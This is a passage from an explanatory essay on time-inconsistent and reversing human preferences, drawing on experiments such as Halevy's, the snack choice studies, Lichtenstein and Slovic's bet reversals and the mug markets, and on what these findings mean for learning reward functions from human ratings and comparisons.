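Because only the fifth axiom fails, a larger state is enough to restore a Markov reward. If the state includes a clock showing time t, the reward for each action can be its original value divided by 1 + t. Buying at time 0 then earns −1, exercising at time 1 earns −8, and enjoying the benefits at time 2 earns 10. With no further discount, the total is 1, which matches the woman's valuation at the entrance. A machine with this reward would buy the membership and then exercise, because once in the gym it would still gain −8 + 10 = 2 by doing so.

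Time matters whenever the agent can reach the same place at different times. Under the same ranking, the woman would go home if she started inside the gym at time 0, but exercise if she got there at time 1. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that in some environments, no agent following a rule that ignores the time can carry out the plan that looked best at the start.

However, this reward matches only the preferences of the woman at the entrance. The woman in the gym weighs the same exercise and benefits at −16 and 15. No rescaling turns −8 and 10 into −16 and 15, because the first pair adds up to a gain and the second to a loss. A clock-dependent reward could also be built for the woman in the gym, but a machine maximizing it would go home. Adding the clock therefore repairs the failure of the axiom by fixing in advance whose ranking counts. It does not settle which ranking an assistant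 ought to serve.

### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways such a person might behave. A resolute agent sticks to the plan that was best at the start, whatever she feels later, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent makes the best plan from where she stands at each step and assumes she will follow it. She buys the membership expecting to exercise, then goes home. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will do later and chooses the best first step given that prediction. She knows she would go home from the gym, so at the entrance she is choosing between −1 for joining and 0 for not joining, and she doesn't join.

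With exponential discounting, all three agents would do the same thing. Here, as valued from the entrance, the resolute agent ends up with 1, the naive agent with −1 and the sophisticated agent with 0. The sophisticated agent foresees that she won't exercise, so she avoids wasting the fee, but she still misses the exercise. She would therefore pay up to 1 for a contract that forced her to exercise. The other two would not pay for one because both expect to exercise anyway, although the naive agent is wrong about this. Economists therefore often treat demand for commitment, a willingness to restrict one's own future choices, as a sign of sophistication.

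None of this shows which kind of agent people are, or how common such reversals are outside these examples. The same behaviour can have several explanations, since a woman who never joins the gym may be sophisticated or may just dislike exercise. This is a serious problem for a machine that tries to infer her reward by watching her.

### Impatience measured on one day

In many studies of discounting, participants answer all the questions in one sitting. A participant might state what sum today she values as much as $50 in a month, and what sum in a month she values as much as $50 in two months. If the first sum is smaller, her impatience falls with delay. Researchers haven't seen anyone change a plan in these studies, though they often report this pattern as time inconsistency. A participant who is short of cash with rent due today may be impatient now, expect to be patient next month, and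 then be exactly as patient as she expected.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that this kind of study runs together.

- Stationarity: on any one day, her choice between two dated payments depends on the amounts and on the gap between the dates, and not on how far away the pair is.
- Time invariance: she makes the same choice on different days about payments that are equally far away.
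- Time consistency: she makes the same choice about the same two dated payments, whichever day she makes it.

To test all three, an experimenter needs three numbers. Let x₁ be the smallest payment next week for which a participant would give up $100 today. Let x₂ be the smallest payment in week 5 for which she says today that she would give up $100 in week 4. Let x₃ be her answer to that second question when week 4 arrives. Stationarity means x₁ = x₂, time invariance means x₁ = x₃, and time consistency means x₂ = x₃. Any two of these equations imply the third. Strotz's result assumes time invariance, as did most later work on the subject, according to Halevy. A failure of stationarity implies a change of mind only under that assumption.

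Stationarity is close to the memoryless axiom, with waiting as the transition that comes first. A time-consistent person who violates stationarity is like the robot's owner with a settled view about Fridays, and a reward can represent her preferences if the state includes the time. A time-inconsistent person is like the owner who changes her mind when Friday comes. Her ranking may even be stationary on each day, if she discounts exponentially on both days but at different rates. Each ranking then satisfies the fifth axiom as far as these questions test it, but no single reward represents both.

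The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. In his example, a person's preferences about when to have wine violate stationarity, but she never disagrees with her future self about whether to have wine on a given day.

### What students did when the money came due

Halevy ran this test with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He used their weekly tutorials so that they could collect later payments without an extra trip. In each row of a list, a student chose between $100 and a payment a week later, which ranged from $99 to $110 in one-dollar steps. The row at which she switched to waiting showed about how much she had to be paid to wait the week. Four weeks after the first session, she filled in the list for weeks 4 and 5 again without seeing her old answers, and a coin toss decided which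 set of answers counted. All the students also filled in lists with amounts a tenth as large. Halevy paid most students based on those lists and a randomly chosen few based on the $100 lists.

In a second version, he did not tell students that they would choose again, and only their later choices counted. This guarded against the worry that students in the first version might repeat their answers simply to avoid a gamble on the coin. The $100 lists gave these results:

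| Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent | First version (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 41 | 22 |
| No | No | Yes | 15 | 3 |
| Yes | No | No | 25 | 12 |
| No | Yes | No | 12 | 6 |
| No | No | No | 24 | 16 |

A student who fitted the textbook account of hyperbolic discounting would be in the fourth row, impatient about today, patient about week 4, and impatient again when week 4 arrived. In the first version, nine of the twelve students in that row deviated in the opposite direction, so only 3 of the 117 students fitted the account. In the second version, 5 of the 59 did.

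The table also shows that answers from a single session predict changes of mind poorly. In the first version, 61 students were time-inconsistent, but 25 of them had given stationary answers on the first day, so a one-day study would have classed them as consistent. Another 15 students gave non-stationary answers and then kept to them, so the same study would have wrongly classed them as inconsistent.

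A student who wavers by a single dollar fails the test of exact equality. When Halevy allowed a one-dollar difference, the share of time-consistent students in the first version rose from 48% to 60%. Of the 61 who failed the exact test, 37 had become less patient when the money was at hand and 24 more patient, a split not clearly different from what random wavering would produce. Some of those who became less patient may have needed cash. Eighteen of the 37 were among the 25 students who had refused every delayed payment on at least one of the two lists with money on the spot. A student who is unexpectedly broke in week 4 has learned something new, and a state that includes her bank balance might represent her perfectly well.

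Risk is another complication, because money today is certain while money promised for next month might not arrive. A student who distrusts the experimenter may want cash now, yet be happy to wait a fifth week if she already has to wait four. In their study of time preferences, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger describe an experiment in which James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger made the risk explicit. People favoured the earlier payment when it was certain and the later one had an 80% chance of arriving. They appeared more patient when the chances were 50% for the earlier payment and 40% for the later one. This is the common-ratio pattern again, so some apparent present bias may be a failure of independence, which a clock does not fix, rather than of the fifth axiom.

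### Work

Even a perfect experiment with money would be weak evidence of when people want to enjoy things, because they can save or borrow money. A student with a credit card could take whichever payment is worth more at her bank's interest rate and spend it whenever she likes. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided this problem by asking people to schedule tedious work.

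The researchers recruited 102 people from a subject pool at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks, and analysed the choices of 80. Participants copied rows of blurry Greek letters and completed short games of Tetris, with each task taking a little under a minute. In week 1, they divided each kind of task between week 2 and week 3. In week 2 they divided the tasks again, but now the first portion was due that day. Depending on the exchange rate, each extra task in week 2 reduced the work in week 3 by between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks. The researchers drew one of each participant's decisions at random, and the participant had to carry it out. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, however they had scheduled the work, so the pay gave them no reason to prefer either week.

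A week in advance, participants assigned an average of 26.6 tasks out of a possible 50 to the earlier date. When they chose on that date, they assigned 24.1, about 9% fewer. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a quasi-hyperbolic model and estimated a β of 0.89 for work. The same people also divided cash payments between dates, and the estimated β for money was 0.97, or 0.99 when the analysis covered only three-week delays. The journal version, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), again reports very limited time inconsistency for money.

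Participants are unlikely to have discovered that the tasks were duller than they had thought. They had to complete ten tasks of each kind before every round of decisions, so they knew in week 1 what the work was like. They might have had unexpected demands on their time in week 2, but such surprises should make people want to keep their options open.

Augenblick and colleagues tested this in week 4, when a new round of work began. Until then, a participant's early decisions had a 10% chance of being the ones that counted. Participants could now raise that chance to 90%, which made it hard to change their minds later. When this option was free, 47 of the 80 chose it. In the first round, these 47 had postponed an average of 3.6 tasks when the work day arrived, compared with 0.9 for the others. So the people who chose to restrain themselves had put off more work on average, as we would expect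 of sophisticated agents.

Most participants would not pay 25 cents to restrict their later choices. When restriction cost that much, 91% preferred flexibility, and when flexibility cost 25 cents, 90% preferred restriction. But the average change of mind moved only two or three tasks of under a minute each, so preventing it may have been worth less than 25 cents. This experiment can't show what people would pay to control a larger problem.

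Halevy doubts that the contrast between work and money is real. Participants made their first decisions about work in the laboratory and their later ones online, and the later ones were nine times as likely to count. Either difference might have affected their answers. He notes that in a replication by the same researchers with equal probabilities, the gap between early and late decisions was significant only at high interest rates. However, the chance that a decision would not count may have hidden some of the bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. If that holds generally, experiments that randomly select one of many decisions to carry out tend to underestimate present bias.

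### Snacks and groceries

Food gives larger effects. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, use a numerical example to show why a person might change her mind even when both options arrive together. Suppose a healthy snack is worth 25 when she eats it and 200 later, while an unhealthy one is worth 100 at each time. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the values on the spot are

- healthy: 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125;
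- unhealthy: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.

If she chooses in advance, β applies to everything, and the healthy snack wins by 112.5 to 100.

To test whether people do this, Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to 200 employees at banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each employee picked one of six snacks for delivery a week later. Two were healthy (an apple and a banana) and four were not (two chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts). The researchers returned at the agreed time and, without mentioning the first choice, asked which snack the person wanted now. If people felt bound by their first choice, the researchers told them they could have any of the snacks.

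In advance, 99 of the 200 chose fruit. When the snacks arrived, about 70 of those 99 took something unhealthy instead, and only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Random wavering can't explain this, because if people's tastes had been the same on both days, about as many would have switched to fruit as away from it.

Hunger mattered too, and Read and van Leeuwen varied it by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Of the people who were hungry neither when they ordered nor when the snack came, 74% chose fruit in advance, compared with 22% of those who were hungry both times. People who expected to be full when the snack came were still more likely to order an unhealthy one if they were hungry when they ordered, because their present appetite distorted their prediction of what they would want. This mistake doesn't explain the main result, however. People who were full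 both times could predict their later appetite from their current one, yet the share of them who chose fruit fell from 74% in advance to about 30% when the snack came.

A weakness of the study is that participants lost nothing by naming a healthy snack to a stranger, so some may have done so just to make a good impression. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, raised the stakes a little. They worked with grocery shops in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, where 389 customers signed up for free home deliveries without knowing that they were in an experiment. Each customer filled a $10 basket from a list of twenty foods, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the delivery person brought the basket and some extra items, and unexpectedly offered up to four swaps.

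Forty-six percent of the customers swapped at least one item. The new baskets had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the swaps were random. In Chicago, all the fruit and vegetables could spoil and none of the snacks could, which might also have explained the results. Sadoff and colleagues therefore used mainly perishable foods of both kinds in Los Angeles, and they found the same pattern. Still, most people left most of the basket unchanged, and only one customer used all four swaps. *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating* also found a modest difference. Lunches that people ordered ahead had about 100 fewer calories, or roughly a tenth less, than lunches they ordered to eat immediately.

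Before a later delivery, Sadoff and colleagues asked customers whether they wanted the chance to make swaps again or would rather stick to their order. Overall, 53% chose to stick to it. Customers who had made swaps the first time were less likely to commit (44%) than those who had not (60%), the opposite of what happened in Berkeley. Naive agents behave this way, failing to protect the plans they are likely to depart from. As a result, offering commitment made no measurable difference to what people received.

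Many of the 60% may have refused the extra items because they didn't want them, since a customer who liked her first basket lost nothing by turning them down. The Chicago question also made bringing more food sound like a favour, but the negative relationship remained in Los Angeles, where the researchers reworded the question to say that either answer was no trouble. Sadoff and colleagues also cite a laboratory study by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin in which people seemed to understand less than a quarter of their own self-control problems. Together, the evidence suggests that most people are between naive and sophisticated, and probably closer to naive. It gives little support to the idea that they are resolute, at least about food.

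### How large the bias is

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), which covers 86 studies, is the broadest source on the typical size of present bias. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimate a β of 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, they estimate a β of 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. The bias for work lies between those for money and for things people consume.

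Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) found weaker effects in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*. They collected 220 estimates from 28 articles in which participants divided a budget between two dates, as in the Berkeley experiment. In the working-paper version (2019), they put the average β at about 0.98 for money and 0.88 for work in one analysis, and 0.99 and 0.91 in another. They also found signs that studies that found strong present bias were more likely to be published. Two methods of correcting for this gave a β for work of 0.90 and 0.93, while a third gave 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias.

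Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as the present. Among the studies of money, Imai and colleagues found stronger present bias when participants received the "immediate" payment before leaving the session than when it arrived later the same day. They also mention an experiment on work in which a few hours' delay removed much of the effect. If the present lasts only an hour or two, a payment that arrives by the evening is already in the future, and measuring time in days is too coarse to describe the preference.

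If a person has a β of 0.938 and doesn't otherwise discount the future, $100 today is worth as much to her as $106.60 at any later date. She will take $100 now over $105 next week, but if both payments are at least a week away, she will wait for any extra amount. Her plans can change only when the later payment is between $100 and $106.60, so she would wait for $110 in either case. With a β of 0.75, the range extends to about $133.

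At either value, the woman in the gym would stay and exercise. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting and δ = 1, exercising is worth −16 + 30β to her once she has joined, which is negative only if β is below about 0.53. Skalse and Abate's example therefore needs a much stronger bias than people show on average. At a β of 0.75, she would break her plan to exercise if the benefits were worth 20 rather than 30, since −16 + 0.75 × 20 = −1. So average people should mostly break plans that were only just worth making.

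But a small bias can do a lot of harm if the same choice comes up every day. Suppose a form takes 100 units of effort to fill in, and each day of delay adds 6 more. For a person with a β of 0.938, doing it today counts as 100 units and doing it tomorrow counts as 0.938 × 106, or about 99.4, so she decides on tomorrow. The next day she faces the same comparison and delays again. If she is naive, this can go on indefinitely, and after seventeen days the delay has added more effort than the form first required. Her ability to predict her own choices matters more here than the exact size of β. A sophisticated person with the same β would delay by a day at most, because she can see that waiting two days counts as 0.938 × 112, or about 105, which is worse than doing it now.

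The averages also hide large differences between people. In the Berkeley experiment, 56% of participants were present-biased about work, but 29% took on more work when the day came than they had planned. For money, nearly 60% had a β close to 1. A participant's β for money was almost uncorrelated with her β for work, so data on how she handles payments would barely help a machine predict whether she keeps to her work schedule.

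## Two bets that are ranked one way by choice and the other way by price

The people in those experiments changed their minds between one date and another. People can also contradict themselves within a single session, about the same two bets, depending on whether they choose between the bets or put a price on each. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs like this one:

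- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet is worth $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets again, one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

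The students chose the safe bet 51% of the time. In 83% of those cases, they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Economists call this pattern a preference reversal, but the name choice–price reversal distinguishes it from a change of mind over time.

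Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone setting a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. This inflates the price of the long shot more, because the safe bet needs hardly any adjustment. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value and the safe bets 7 cents below. Someone choosing between the bets has no such starting point, because she can compare them directly, feature by feature. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked a different group for the most they would pay, rather than the least they would accept, prices were lower and the contradictions were less one-sided (51% in the usual direction and 27% in the other).

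### Attempts to make the effect disappear

Students might answer carelessly when the bets are imaginary, so in another experiment Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 students play for real money, answer every question three times, and hear their earlier answers before giving a final one. The students still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet.

The next experiment took place on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and the players' own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972; published in a journal in 1973) reports 53 complete games by 44 players. After a player named a selling price for a bet, the dealer spun a roulette wheel to generate an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet at the offered amount. Otherwise, the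 player had to play the bet. Players therefore gained nothing by exaggerating their price, because it affected whether the sale happened but not how much the dealer paid.

The players chose the safe bet in 229 of 484 pairs and priced the long shot higher in 185 of those (81%). When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher 10% of the time. The casino game also included losing bets that mirrored the winning ones. If people set prices by starting from the largest amount at stake, they should exaggerate how bad the losing long shot is, and they did. When players chose the losing long shot, they gave the other bet a better price 76% of the time. A taste for gambling, or a habit of asking for too much, would have pushed these prices the other way.

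The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted the finding, and the abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible explanations, including that the earlier experimenters had been psychologists. They paid some students a flat fee and others according to their decisions, let them say they were indifferent, and asked for prices both before and after the choices. In some sessions they avoided the language of buying and selling, in case it prompted people to bargain. Of the students who chose the safe bet, 56% priced the long shot higher when the fee was flat, and 70% did so when real money depended on their answers. Of those who chose the long shot, 11% and 13% respectively priced the safe bet higher.

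Experience in a market reduces the effect. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether had people bid for the bets in repeated auctions. The effect appeared in the first round, but after five rounds most bids agreed with the choices. This is of limited help in learning people's preferences, since most questions come up once and without an auction.

### How much of it is noise

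Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could explain their results. They assumed that each person truly prefers one of the bets and makes mistakes at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. No pair of error rates fitted any of their three experiments.

However, this test assumes that people who prefer the safe bet make mistakes as often as people who prefer the long shot. Suppose that 23% of the students prefer the safe bet and always choose it, but are equally likely to price either bet higher. The other 77% prefer the long shot and always price it higher, but choose the safe bet by mistake 36% of the time. Then 51% choose the safe bet and only about 12% price it higher, as in the first experiment, although everyone has a single stable preference.

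In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations of choices and valuations stable preferences could produce when responses are noisy. They then checked 323 earlier experiments, and 424 from the two studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, against these predictions. In 70–80% of the experiments, people chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied. Yet even under strict assumptions about noise, 80–90% of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences.

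Data on individuals gave a different result. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided the McGranaghan experiments, in which the same people gave both choices and valuations, into 84 groups, and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them. But people looked more cautious when choosing in only about half of the groups, and when valuing in the rest. So the instability seems real, but people may price riskier bets too generously only for some kinds of question. The newer data do not directly test the original effect, because the McGranaghan participants stated an amount that would make two options equally good, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic's students priced each bet alone.

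Noise also explains the original experiments poorly. In the example above, most people make the wrong choice more than a third of the time, which suggests they barely care which bet they get. But 65% of the students in the first experiment never described a preference as slight, and they reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted them.

### A cycle or two rankings

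Suppose a student chooses the safe bet, then prices it at $3.80 and the long shot at $5.50. If each price is an amount she likes exactly as much as the bet, and she prefers more money to less, then

safe bet ≻ long shot ~ $5.50 ≻ $3.80 ~ safe bet.

Her preferences run in a circle, which violates transitivity, so no reward can represent them.

This conclusion assumes that choosing and pricing express the same preference relation, but perhaps they don't. Her choices may form one consistent ranking, with the safe bet on top, and her prices another, with the long shot on top. Each ranking could then have its own reward, as with the robot's owner who changes her mind by Friday.

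A third possibility is that the student violates independence rather than transitivity. Naming a selling price enters her in a compound lottery, which ends either in a sale at a random price set by the roulette wheel or in playing the bet. If she violates independence, the best price to name may differ from what the bet is worth to her. Her choices could then be transitive and her prices sensible, even though the two rank the bets differently.

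Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. To deal with the third, they used the prices only to rank the bets. If a pair came up for payment, the participant played either the bet she had chosen or the one she had priced higher. Reversals were still common.

To separate the other two, they added choices between each bet and a sure amount. They then looked at reversals in which this amount lay between the two prices, as $4.50 does for the student above. Her prices imply that she would take the long shot over $4.50, and $4.50 over the safe bet. What she actually chooses shows where the contradiction comes from:

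| Choices involving the sure $4.50 | Interpretation | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot over $4.50, and $4.50 over safe bet | The choices themselves form a cycle | 10% |
| $4.50 over both bets | She priced the long shot too high | 66% |
| Both bets over $4.50 | She priced the safe bet too low | 6% |
| Safe bet over $4.50, and $4.50 over long shot | Both prices were wrong | 18% |

So in nine cases out of ten, the choices were transitive but the prices ranked the bets differently. Some people in the remaining tenth may have just made a mistake in one of the three choices. Some training methods allow cyclic preferences, but they would do little for a person whose choices are already transitive and whose prices imply a different order.

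Calling a price "too high", as the table does, assumes that prices should be judged against choices. The experiment shows that the two conflict, but it can't show that the choices reflect the person's real preferences. Someone who trusted prices more could use the same data to argue that the choices were mistaken.

### The money pump

The usual argument that something is wrong with such a person is that a trader could take her money indefinitely. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student whose answers provide an example. He had an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points with the long shot, and otherwise lost 150. The safe bet gave him a 35/36 chance of winning 400, and otherwise he lost 100. He chose the safe bet three times out of three, but his final prices were 550 for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. If he acts on all these answers:

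1. The trader sells him the long shot for 550 points.
2. The trader offers to swap it for the safe bet. He prefers the safe bet, so he agrees.
3. The trader buys the safe bet back for 400 points.

He again owns no bets, and he has lost 150 points without playing anything. The trader can then start again.

The argument assumes that the student would buy the long shot at the price he named for selling it, although people generally pay less for a bet than they would ask for it. It also assumes that he considers each offer separately, without remembering the last round or anticipating the next, and that his answers stay the same as his points run out. Finally, the trader has to know both the student's choices and his prices.

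The pump alternates between pricing and choosing, so it works equally well on someone with cyclic preferences and on someone who has one ranking for choice and another for price. Its success therefore doesn't show which kind of person has been exploited. A trader who offered only choices could exploit the 10% whose choices form a cycle, but not a person who prefers the safe bet to $4.50 and $4.50 to the long shot.

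After the real-money experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to resolve their contradictions. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after seeing the money pump. The last two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. One student who defended his answers said he had used "two different models" and that, for betting, both were "sound enough". Another said the long shot had seemed worth a different amount when there was nothing to compare it with.

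These reactions suggest that the pump predicts people's behavior poorly, though it did persuade some of them that they had made a mistake. An automated assistant may be easier to exploit. If it bought at this student's prices and swapped according to his choices, it would lose 150 points a round until someone stopped it.

### Ratings and comparisons as feedback

Reward learning estimates a reward function from what people choose, compare or rate. Suppose one learner is trained only on the choices of the student with the $3.80 and $5.50 prices, and another only on her prices. The first learner will assign the higher reward to the safe bet, and the second to the long shot. More data of the same kind will make each learner more confident but won't resolve their disagreement. If a third learner is trained on both kinds of data, its estimate may depend on how much of each kind it gets.

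When language-model developers collect feedback, they face a similar choice between asking people to rate each response separately, say from 1 to 7, and asking them to pick the better of two. A rating resembles a price in that the person judges one thing at a time, but the analogy is loose. In earlier work on gambles, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that ratings of attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the probabilities, while prices depended on the payoffs. So these findings are no reason to expect ratings of text to err in a particular direction.

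Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. They counted the higher-rated response as the preferred one and found that the ratings disagreed with the comparisons in about 59% of pairs. In most of these pairs, only one method produced a tie. The two methods gave opposite preferences in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which neither produced a tie.

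Thirteen people gave the ratings and a different 13 made the comparisons, so even that third doesn't measure how often individuals contradict themselves. People also disagree a lot when they give the same kind of feedback. In the comparisons, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a point when just one side called a tie. GPT-3.5, used as an AI judge, gave both kinds of feedback on 42,000 pairs, which avoids the problem of different judges. Its ratings and comparisons favoured opposite responses in 9% of pairs, or 38% of those without a tie. For both humans and GPT-3.5, the responses in contradictory pairs were closer in quality than those in consistent pairs.

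Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each new question, Alpaca generated 64 responses and the reward model picked the best. Human judges compared the chosen responses with those of a stronger model. Alpaca's responses won 34% of the time without a reward model, 39% with the one trained on ratings and 45% with the one trained on comparisons. When human judges rated each response separately, the gains over using no reward model were 5 points for ratings and about 4 for comparisons. Comparisons therefore looked like much better training data only when the judges were also comparing. But both reward models improved the responses under both tests, so the rewards learned from the two kinds of feedback were far from opposite overall.

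Any measure of disagreement between the two methods needs a baseline for how often people agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small one from ten participants, who compared the same responses again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. A reversal between a rating and a comparison may often reflect only this inconsistency, particularly when the responses are close.

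Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no settled preference to report, especially on questions about values. They draw on Lichtenstein and Slovic's work, among other evidence. In a dataset of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The effect is large, but it does not show which verdict was right, because the removed annotators may also have had different views about harm.

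Neither comparing responses nor scoring them separately is better in every respect. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had AI judges evaluate pairs of responses, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of the judges' comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by their separate scores. But *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, found that AI judges scored responses more accurately when they saw two side by side. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that human experts judging aesthetics agreed more in comparisons than in ratings, partly because they used the rating scale differently. One annotator gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

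A developer can also combine ratings and comparisons, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) does with a statistical model of both. This makes sense if both are noisy measurements of the same preference, since each can correct the other's errors. If they reflect different rankings, as prices and choices mostly did in Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's experiment, the developer still has to decide which ranking the reward should follow. To find out which is true, the developer would need the same annotators to rate and compare the same responses, then do both again a few days later.

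## Mugs, frames and the reference point

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's study, students who imagined owning a bet asked more for it than other students offered. People do the same with ordinary goods, and economists call the gap the endowment effect. The usual explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. Whether a reward can express such a preference depends on what sets the reference point.

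### The mug markets

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, first had 44 Cornell students trade tokens. The experimenters told each student how much they would pay her for a token. Half the students owned a token and half could buy one, and all of them marked the prices at which they would trade on a list. The experimenters then set the price at which supply met demand. The students made 33 trades over three rounds, as the experimenters expected.

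Next the experimenters gave every other student a coffee mug that cost $6 in the campus bookshop, and ran four more rounds under the same rules, with only one round to count. Because they had handed out the mugs without regard to who liked mugs, about half of them, or 11, should have changed hands in each round. Students actually traded 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that. Across four such experiments, students made 91% of the expected trades in tokens but only 31% in goods, so the trouble of trading can't explain the difference.

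Owners might still have asked too much out of a habit of bargaining. In another experiment, Kahneman and colleagues therefore drew the price at random, so that misstating a value could not get anyone a better price. The median seller wanted $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

A third group helped show that the gap comes mostly from sellers' reluctance to give up the mug rather than buyers' reluctance to pay for it. These "choosers" had no mug and decided, at each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers faced the same decision, since they too went home with either a mug or the money. Yet the median seller valued the mug at $7.12, while the median chooser valued it at $3.12, close to the median buyer's $2.87.

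Knetsch had found the same thing without using money. In a class that had received mugs, 89% kept them when offered a chocolate bar in exchange. In a class that had received chocolate, only 10% swapped it for a mug. When a third class could choose between the two, 56% took the mug.

### Does the procedure create the gap?

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, suspected that participants misunderstood what the experimenters were asking. They first repeated Kahneman and colleagues' procedure and found the gap. When they then combined the precautions from earlier studies, including anonymity, training in how the random price works, and paid practice, the gap for mugs disappeared. They concluded that the gap reflects confusion about the task and is not evidence of loss aversion.

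Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the experiment and again found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent gap for lotteries, which Plott and Zeiler had used only for practice. Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* that nobody had trained the participants to value lotteries. In Isoni and colleagues' data, nearly a quarter of participants misvalued "lotteries" that always paid a fixed sum, such as 20 pence. This is a good reason to distrust the lottery prices, but it does not show that confusion caused the gap.

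The missing mug gap can also be explained another way. A commenter on *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, a forum post about the 2005 experiment, pointed out that both buyers and sellers held mugs under the new procedure. If holding a mug is enough to shift the reference point, both groups would have become attached to it, and the gap would close even if everyone had understood the task all along. Kahneman and colleagues had the impression from informal pilots that handing the object over made the effect more consistent.

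The most direct evidence against the confusion account is a failed replication. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, followed Plott and Zeiler's design and still found a gap for mugs. The gap appeared even among participants who never made a plainly inferior choice in the practice rounds, and a similar experiment with USB sticks gave the same result. So the gap is sensitive to procedure, but confusion probably doesn't fully explain it.

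### How much more losses weigh

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, puts the reference point into a formula. In the version they published in 1992, cumulative prospect theory, the value of a change x from the reference point is

- v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain;
- v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss.

A gain of $100 is worth 100^0.88, or about 57.5. A loss of $100 is worth −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129.5. An even chance of winning or losing $100 therefore has a value of about −36, and a person with this value function would refuse it unless the prize rose to about $251. The exponent makes each further dollar gained or lost matter a little less. These calculations leave out the full theory's distortion of probabilities. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1979 questions behind the theory with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and twelve of the thirteen original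 contrasts replicated.

The formula fits the mug sellers surprisingly well, but the buyers less so. It predicts that sellers will want 2.25 times as much for a mug as choosers, and they wanted 2.28 times as much ($7.12 compared with $3.12). If buyers had counted the money they paid as a loss, they should have offered about $1.39, but they offered $2.87.

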